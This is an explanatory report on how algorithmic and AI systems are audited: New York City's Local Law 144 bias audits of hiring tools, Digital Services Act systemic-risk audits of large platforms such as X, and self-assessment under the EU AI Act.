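Supporters of mandatory AI audits can reply that Congress didn't wait for perfect standards before requiring audits of internal controls. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) substantially changed how those audits were done. It replaced an earlier standard for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007, five years after Congress imposed the duty. An audit requirement creates paying customers for auditors and gives them cases to learn from, so waiting for mature standards could mean waiting indefinitely.

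This is a good argument against delay, but auditors had much more to build on in 2002. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* dates the main framework for judging internal controls to the early 1990s. The auditors were also already licensed and already examining the same companies' accounts every year. Even so, only a few other countries have similar rules, and no international standard corresponds to AS 2201, according to the SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*.

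AI auditors have to work out their criteria, methods and qualifications all at once. Lawmakers can make this easier by naming a body to write the criteria and setting it a deadline. Until those criteria are written, anyone reading an audit opinion should check which criteria the auditor used and who wrote them before relying on it.

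## What happens when the law prescribes one test, as in New York City's hiring audits?

New York City dealt with the lack of agreed criteria by prescribing a calculation. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

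### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this second condition to three cases:

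- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a human decision.

Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a program as well as on what the program does. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring job applications. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between a skills test and a recruiter's rating, so it needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule the others, so it doesn't need one, though an applicant couldn't tell the two employers apart.

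The law applies only to jobs located at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. It covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. Software that searches for people who haven't applied yet is exempt.

### Who has to do what

| | Role | Penalty under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or employment agency | Makes sure the tool has had an audit in the past year, posts a summary and notifies candidates | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one |
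| Software vendor | Has no duty to audit, but often holds the data and may commission an audit itself | None |
| Independent auditor | Calculates the results, and must have no job with the employer or vendor and no significant financial interest in either | None |
| DCWP | Receives complaints and enforces the law | Not applicable |

Each day that an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or public summary is a separate violation. The city put the duty on employers mainly because vendors are often based outside its jurisdiction.

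The public summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each category. The employer posts it on its own website and keeps it there for at least six months after last using the tool. DCWP does not collect the summaries in one place or approve auditors.

At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process or an accommodation, if one is available. But the rule doesn't require employers to offer another process, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to withdraw unless another law requires an alternative.

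### How to calculate the impact ratio

The rule gives one formula for tools that select people or sort them into groups:

**Impact ratio = selection rate for a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category**

For tools that give scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median.

**Impact ratio = scoring rate for a category ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring category**

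The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two, such as Black women and Asian men. DCWP's rule illustrates the first formula with a tool that screens résumés for several employers:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
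| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |

The tool selected 170 of the 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group, 51.7%, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.84 times that.

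The city seems to have made a mistake in the Hispanic row. In its breakdown by race and sex, the tool selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women. That is 172 of 395 Hispanic applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 instead of the 0.97 in the row. Every other row agrees with the breakdown. Hispanic applicants in the example therefore did about as badly as Black applicants, although by the table's figure they did almost as well as white applicants.

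The 41 Native American applicants are 1.6% of the sample. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category below 2%, but has to justify this and still report the number of applicants and their selection rate. The exception makes statistical sense because one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79, the lowest in the example. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

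But a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. An auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a fairly reliable ratio.

In DCWP's example of the second formula, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. This method can miss differences near the top of the ranking. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

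### Why no result counts as a fail

The calculation follows US federal guidelines on employee selection, which also contain the four-fifths rule. Under that rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may have a "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The employer may then have to justify the method. Regulators are less likely to infer discrimination from a ratio above 0.80, but the employer can still face claims.

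New York adopted the calculation without the threshold. In the culture-fit example, the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with these results could publish them, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

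The law's supporters expected publicity to make a pass/fail threshold unnecessary, because applicants could avoid unfair employers and employers would demand better software. But an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Under Local Law 144, the fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore decide that hiding it is safer.

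That risk may be shrinking at the federal level. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. If federal agencies follow the memo, they will be less likely to investigate a ratio below 0.80. State and city laws would still prohibit discrimination.

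### What the calculation leaves out

A prescribed formula has real advantages. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, which isn't true of auditors who each bring their own methods. It is also cheap, and applicants could in principle compare employers. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor may do more, but an employer can comply without any of the following:

- Evidence that the scores predict who will do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would tend to get excellent impact ratios.
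- Any comparison by age, disability or religion.
- Interviews with developers or recruiters, which internal auditors use to find out why a team made a choice.
- An examination of the model or its training data to explain why one group does worse.
- Separate results for different kinds of job.

The last omission matters because DCWP lets employers that use the same tool combine their data, even if they hire for different positions. Suppose the tool passes 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one employer, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.50. Combined, 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women pass, so both employers can publish a ratio of 1.00.

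*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found something similar in real data. Women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the auditors separated the results by stage and type of job, the ratio between the sexes fell to 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Salary gaps also persisted in 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that a New York audit would have missed all this. That is slightly unfair, since a New York auditor counts the people who get through screening, which may be well before anyone is hired. But the auditor wouldn't have to separate the results by salary or hours.

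Lam and colleagues designed a broader criterion audit for the same law. It would catch more problems, but its result depends more on who the auditor is.

Even a law that prescribes one test leaves a lot to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York City's rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can also limit the data to one period or region, as long as the audit summary explains why.

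### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

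| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether the other 95% or so were breaking the law. An employer without a public audit may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it decided not to publish, or one that it posted where the students didn't find it. An employer that posted no notice may have sent it to applicants by post or email instead, which the law allows, and the students wouldn't have seen it because they didn't apply for jobs.

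Some of these employers are acting legally and others aren't, but an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what software each employer uses and how much weight it gives the output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

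The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ among employers such as restaurants and warehouses. More audits have appeared since. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit under the law, and by early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, but nobody knows how many to expect because there is no list of the tools in use.

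### Why the published results look so good

The audits the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. However, when Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024), some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

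Selective publication is probably the main reason for the difference. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Neither study can prove how common selective publication is. The interviewees may have had unusual clients, and some interviewees earn money from extra services that a company with a bad result might buy.

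Omitting groups may also make the audit results look better. Employers left out 20% of the impact ratios because the category was below the 2% threshold, and most of these were for Indigenous groups. One published audit gave no ratios by race.

Employers and auditors can also affect the result through their choice of data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city gives almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Other interviewees described clients with no record of applicants' sex or race. One such client assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. Auditors also reported that people in the field were guessing race and sex from applicants' names, although DCWP forbids using inferred data.

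Auditors often struggled to get any data at all. The employer has the legal duty to have the audit done, but the vendor usually controls the system, and the law gives the auditor no right to the vendor's records. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process. Auditors said that vendors worried about trade secrets and that non-disclosure agreements blocked access to data the auditors needed.

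The interviewees also disagreed about what the law required of an auditor. Some sold advice on fixing a tool along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. Another department of the same employer did a few of the early audits, on the grounds that it was independent enough.

Most interviewees supported the law's aims, and some saw benefits that the published ratios don't show. Clients wrote down how their AI systems worked and began to discuss responsible use, sometimes for the first time. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which is always awful but makes the next ones better. But Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime, partly because vendors and large employers had successfully lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools it covers.

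### How well the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies.

The staff concluded that enforcement was ineffective. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP received very few complaints and hadn't tried to find out why.

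Even if the hotline had worked perfectly, applicants would have had trouble complaining, because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool. An applicant is unlikely to know these if the employer never disclosed the tool.

DCWP reviewed the 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, so DCWP may have been right about some of them.

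All 32 companies had published audits, and DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP was therefore less likely to review an employer that used a tool and published nothing than one that had tried to comply. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff found that it could do so and rarely did.

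DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that doesn't look for violations is unlikely to find many. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, checks that employers renew their audits every year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified, according to Timko and Schmidt.

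### What changed in 2026

The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated tools affect the city government's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change any duty under Local Law 144. On 5 October, the Council also held a hearing on ten AI bills. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that several of them would make companies comply with standards that didn't exist yet (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

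DCWP has changed more than the law has. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients published in November, reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. DCWP's new analysts could start looking for employers that use hiring tools without publishing an audit, as the Comptroller's staff recommended.

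## How do outside auditors check a platform's own risk assessment in the EU?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each very large online platform to assess what harm its service might do to society, and an outside firm then checks whether it did so properly. This is a much broader job than in New York, where the auditor performs a single prescribed calculation.

These duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use every month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the list includes services from Meta, X, Google, TikTok, AliExpress and Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classified as a search engine.

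### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the DSA requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. These risks are the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, to elections and public debate, and to public health, children and people's well-being. The platform must do the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks.

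| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The platform | Identifies the risks and judges how likely and severe they are |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | The platform | Adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them |
| Audit (Article 37) | An outside firm that the platform chooses and pays | Checks both of these and the platform's other DSA duties |
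| Implementation report (Article 37) | The platform | Answers each recommendation, with reasons for any refusal |
| Supervision | The Commission | Can use the audit, investigate, and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover |

The audit covers much more than systemic risk. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round, ranging from contact forms to archives of advertisements. Some platforms also make a formal statement for the auditor to check, as company managers do under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In YouTube's first audit, Google asserted that the service had complied "in all material respects", apart from a list of exceptions.

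Platforms publish the audit report about three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Outsiders have trouble seeing anything earlier. The Commission refused to consider releasing one of X's risk assessment reports, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, disagreed with that argument but couldn't overrule the Commission.

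### Why these audits reach AI

AI systems do much of what the DSA regulates, although it isn't an AI law. Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, advertising systems choose who sees each advertisement, and moderation systems find and remove prohibited posts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for auditors, calls for particular attention to all three. An auditor may have to examine the same system as both a safeguard and a source of risk. For example, a moderation system may reduce one risk by removing illegal threats but create another by also removing lawful political posts.

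Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' assessments. Google added to its assessment the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear how many AI-generated videos it had missed.

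A service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it of its status, and the auditor must finish within a year of that date. If OpenAI received its notice for ChatGPT in August 2026, the first audit report is due by about December 2027.

### How the auditor works

A video platform might say, for example, that it now recommends self-harm videos to teenagers less often. Before the audit starts, it must describe its internal controls, explain the relevant algorithms and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test systems, whereas an auditor in New York has no such right to a vendor's records.

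The auditor then combines several kinds of work:

1. **Risk analysis.** The auditor considers how the audit could reach a wrong conclusion. Many teenagers may use the service (inherent risk), the platform's own checks may miss harmful videos (control risk), and the auditor may miss them too, because every user sees different recommendations (detection risk).
2. **Tests of internal controls.** If a team is supposed to review teenagers' recommendations every week, the auditor checks whether it did so and what it did about the problems it found.
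3. **Substantive procedures.** The auditor looks past the controls to the result, for example by using the platform's logs to compare how often teenagers saw such videos before and after the change.
4. **Tests of the algorithm.** The auditor might set up accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds and record what the system recommends to them, either in a simulation or on the live service.
5. **Interviews.** The auditor can question engineers, data scientists, compliance officers and the platform's internal auditors.

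The fourth kind of work is partly optional. Auditors must always analyse the platform's controls and compliance, but they have to test the algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. An auditor who finds the documents convincing could therefore approve a risk assessment without running the recommender system.

Auditors may use samples, but they must justify the sample size and make sure the sample represents groups such as children. A random sample can contain very few children. X, for example, told its auditor that about 3% of its users were minors. At that share, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would include about 30 minors, and a fault affecting one minor in ten would show up in only about three accounts. A separate sample of 1,000 minors would include about 100 affected accounts.

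For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute":

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer.

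The regulation requires the auditor to assess whether the platform identified the right systemic risks, including those specific to a country or language, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. The auditor must also assess whether the safeguards work, partly by comparing the risk before and after the platform introduced them.

However, the auditor bases the criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. The video platform might count its safeguard as successful when complaints from parents fall. The auditor may think this is a poor measure, but if the platform meets the benchmark and the auditor still considers it compliant, the criticism appears only as a comment on a positive conclusion.

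### X's recommender system, from assessment to reply

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest case of a platform and its auditor disagreeing about systemic risk. In its first risk assessment, X (2023) planned improvements to its policies and moderation systems, and gave "special consideration" to how restricting use of its service would affect freedom of expression. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely its systems spread them.

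X hired FTI Consulting to do the audit. A team of ten, including a machine-learning specialist, worked from March to August 2024. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that only FTI had reached negative conclusions on systemic risk. Those conclusions concerned Article 34(2), which requires a platform to consider how its data practices and its recommender, moderation and advertising systems affect the risks, and Article 35(1), which covers mitigation.

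FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of all of these. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but didn't produce it. FTI also objected that X had treated "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" purely as a safeguard. Showing a borderline post to fewer people reduces the risk, but leaving the post up may increase it. FTI expected X to assess both effects.

X refused to carry out the recommendations. According to Albert, it gave three reasons: the Commission was already investigating it, nobody yet knew exactly what the duties required, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. The second and third reasons are somewhat persuasive when the dispute is about how to classify a moderation policy, but they don't explain why X couldn't produce a document it said it had.

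X and its auditor, FTI Consulting, had a similar exchange about Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively. FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) found that accounts with many followers or verified status "appear to be treated differently to regular users" and recommended standard procedures for everyone. A month later, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) rejected this, saying that "context matters". X argued that posts from accounts with many followers spread further, so moderators should look at them first. That would justify reviewing these accounts sooner, but it doesn't address FTI's concern about whether X applied the same rules to them.

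FTI, which audited X, couldn't gather enough evidence to say whether the platform handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. It still rated X "positive with comments" on this obligation. That is hard to reconcile with the EU regulation, which reserves the rating for platforms that have complied. Inconsistent enforcement is a question of compliance, so either the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion or the rating was too generous. FTI also defined reasonable assurance more loosely than the regulation does, as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate for the likely benefits.

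X accepted some of the simpler recommendations. It fixed how users reach its contact forms, and after a negative audit conclusion on its transparency report, it agreed to publish the grounds for users' complaints about its decisions.

In 2025, X replaced its auditor, FTI, with the accounting firm BDO, which drew no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. X's second audit therefore neither confirmed nor rejected FTI's findings about the platform's recommender system.

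### Results of the audit rounds

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. FTI audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, Tech Policy Press reported. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Of these 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

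The most detailed count comes from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG conducted some of the audits itself, so it is not a neutral observer.

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on individual obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
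| Negative conclusions on individual obligations | 11% | 6% |

Another KPMG article counts 18 of the 19 services in 2024 (95%) as negative because it includes qualified opinions, in which an auditor approves the whole with exceptions. According to a 2026 article in the journal Compact, every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. Under the regulation, one negative conclusion is enough for a negative result, so 18 is probably the better figure.

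The overall opinion is of little use to readers, because a platform that breaks one obligation gets the same result as one that breaks dozens. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful, but it is unclear how much of the clear improvement they seem to show comes from obligations dropping out of the count. The three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's negative conclusions can then disappear from the count without any change in its conduct. This happened with X, whose second audit contained no negative conclusions on individual obligations.

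Auditors declined to judge systemic risk most often at the platforms that the Commission was already investigating. In 2024, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35. The 2025 reports divided as follows:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
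| Consider recommender systems and other factors (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Zalando's auditor gave no conclusion on some obligations, citing insufficient evidence. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram in 2025 because so many of their obligations were under investigation.

Auditors were much more willing to fail platforms on specific duties. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of audit conclusions on this duty were negative in 2025. An auditor can check this by comparing dates and reading the messages. Negative conclusions on the transparency of recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024 to none in 2025, although many platforms still said too little about how much weight their systems gave each factor.

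The third round was incomplete on 1 December 2026, so its share of negative opinions can't yet be compared with earlier rounds. Scott and Jahangir report that in this round Pornhub's auditor, FTI, found the platform non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument.

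### Did the auditors check for harm or only for paperwork?

In Albert's view, most first-round auditors examined systemic risk only procedurally, checking whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. The audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. The auditors could have named a feature that the platform should have assessed before launch, but that would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

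The civil society groups Liberties and EPD found that platforms list many safeguards in their reports but publish almost no data that would show whether the safeguards work, such as measurements from before a change or figures on how far the recommender system spreads a type of post. The regulation requires auditors to compare the risk before and after each safeguard. Auditors can ask for unpublished data, but if the platform never measured the risk beforehand, they may have no baseline for the comparison.

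The auditors' main defence is that the duties are vague. KPMG attributes the large number of comments on Articles 34 and 35 to "broad and subjective interpretation" and wants more guidance. The complaint is reasonable because the DSA doesn't say how many harmful recommendations are too many, and an auditor who invented a threshold would be writing policy for the Commission. But vagueness is a weaker reason for not collecting evidence than for not giving a verdict, since an auditor could still measure how often teenagers see self-harm videos and publish the figure without a threshold.

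Clearer criteria may already be helping. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines, and an auditor can do the same. But the guidelines can't fully explain the Pornhub result, because FTI had also failed the company the year before.

The disclaimers are harder to defend. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases not to reach conclusions on matters under investigation. It argued that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Albert also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows such disclaimers. The regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion when they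 can't reach reasonable assurance. But an investigation doesn't remove any evidence the auditor already has, and FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation.

The Commission was more satisfied with the first round of audits than its critics were. *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported a Commission official's view that the audits were largely a success and that many companies were already correcting their faults, though the official didn't rule out further action. The Commission has never treated the audits as decisive, and its regulation describes them as one source of information among several.

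### What the Commission found

The Commission's own cases show what an examination of systemic risk can uncover:

| Platform | Auditor's conclusion on systemic risk | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | None in 2024 (KPMG) | Fined it €550 million and found that it had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| TikTok | None in 2024 (KPMG) | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
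| X | Negative in 2024 (FTI), none in 2025 on matters under investigation (BDO) | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 over transparency, with systemic risk still under investigation at the time |

In its AliExpress decision, quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission found that the system for detecting illegal products didn't work properly and that the marketplace didn't properly enforce its penalties for traders who sold them. Traders could also evade product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. An auditor could have looked for that last fault by listing a few test products, which the regulation allows. The Commission had more time and stronger powers than KPMG, so KPMG might not have found everything. But KPMG's disclaimer left the public with no independent conclusion until the Commission finished.

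To reach its preliminary findings on TikTok, the Commission used the company's risk assessments, its internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*. That summary doesn't mention the audit. TikTok can contest the findings. In November 2026, the Commission announced another preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA (European Commission, 2026).

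The fine against X concerned transparency, including an ad archive that lacked essential data and was hard to use, so it doesn't settle whether FTI was right about X's recommender system. To comply with the decision, X proposed an action plan that includes another independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators advise the European Commission, said in June 2026 that the plan's audit measures were insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan after clarifying several points. X must carry out all the recommendations from this new audit, whereas it can reject recommendations from the ordinary yearly audit if it gives reasons.

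## When does the EU AI Act let a provider assess itself?

The EU's AI Act lets providers of most systems it classes as high-risk assess those systems themselves before putting them on the market. A public authority may look at the assessment afterwards, but no outside firm has to check it. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, an outside firm checks each covered platform's assessment of its own risks every year.

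Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit and policing. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift. In either case, the provider needs a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out who carries out the assessment. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there are no results to evaluate yet.

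### Internal control and the notified body

The first route is internal control, which the Act describes in Annex VI. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text, which is very short. The provider does three things:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI, managing data, reporting serious incidents and deciding who is responsible for what.
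2. It examines the technical documentation, which covers the system's design, training data, test results and known limits, and judges whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance, and adds the CE mark. It keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. No outside body assesses the system or issues a certificate, so internal control resembles section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without the auditor's attestation.

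The second route involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another one. This stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favourable result.

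The notified body first examines the quality management system and decides whether it satisfies Article 17. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed and it has given reasons for its request.

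If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for regulated products. If the system fails, the body must give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider still signs the declaration of conformity. The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically, can visit the provider's premises, and decides whether any planned change to the AI system requires a new assessment.

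Even when a notified body does the assessment, it mainly checks the provider's own work. If it trusts the provider's test results, it may never run the system. It gets the deepest access last, and only if the other checks prove insufficient, which is the reverse of the order Casper and colleagues would recommend for finding hidden faults.

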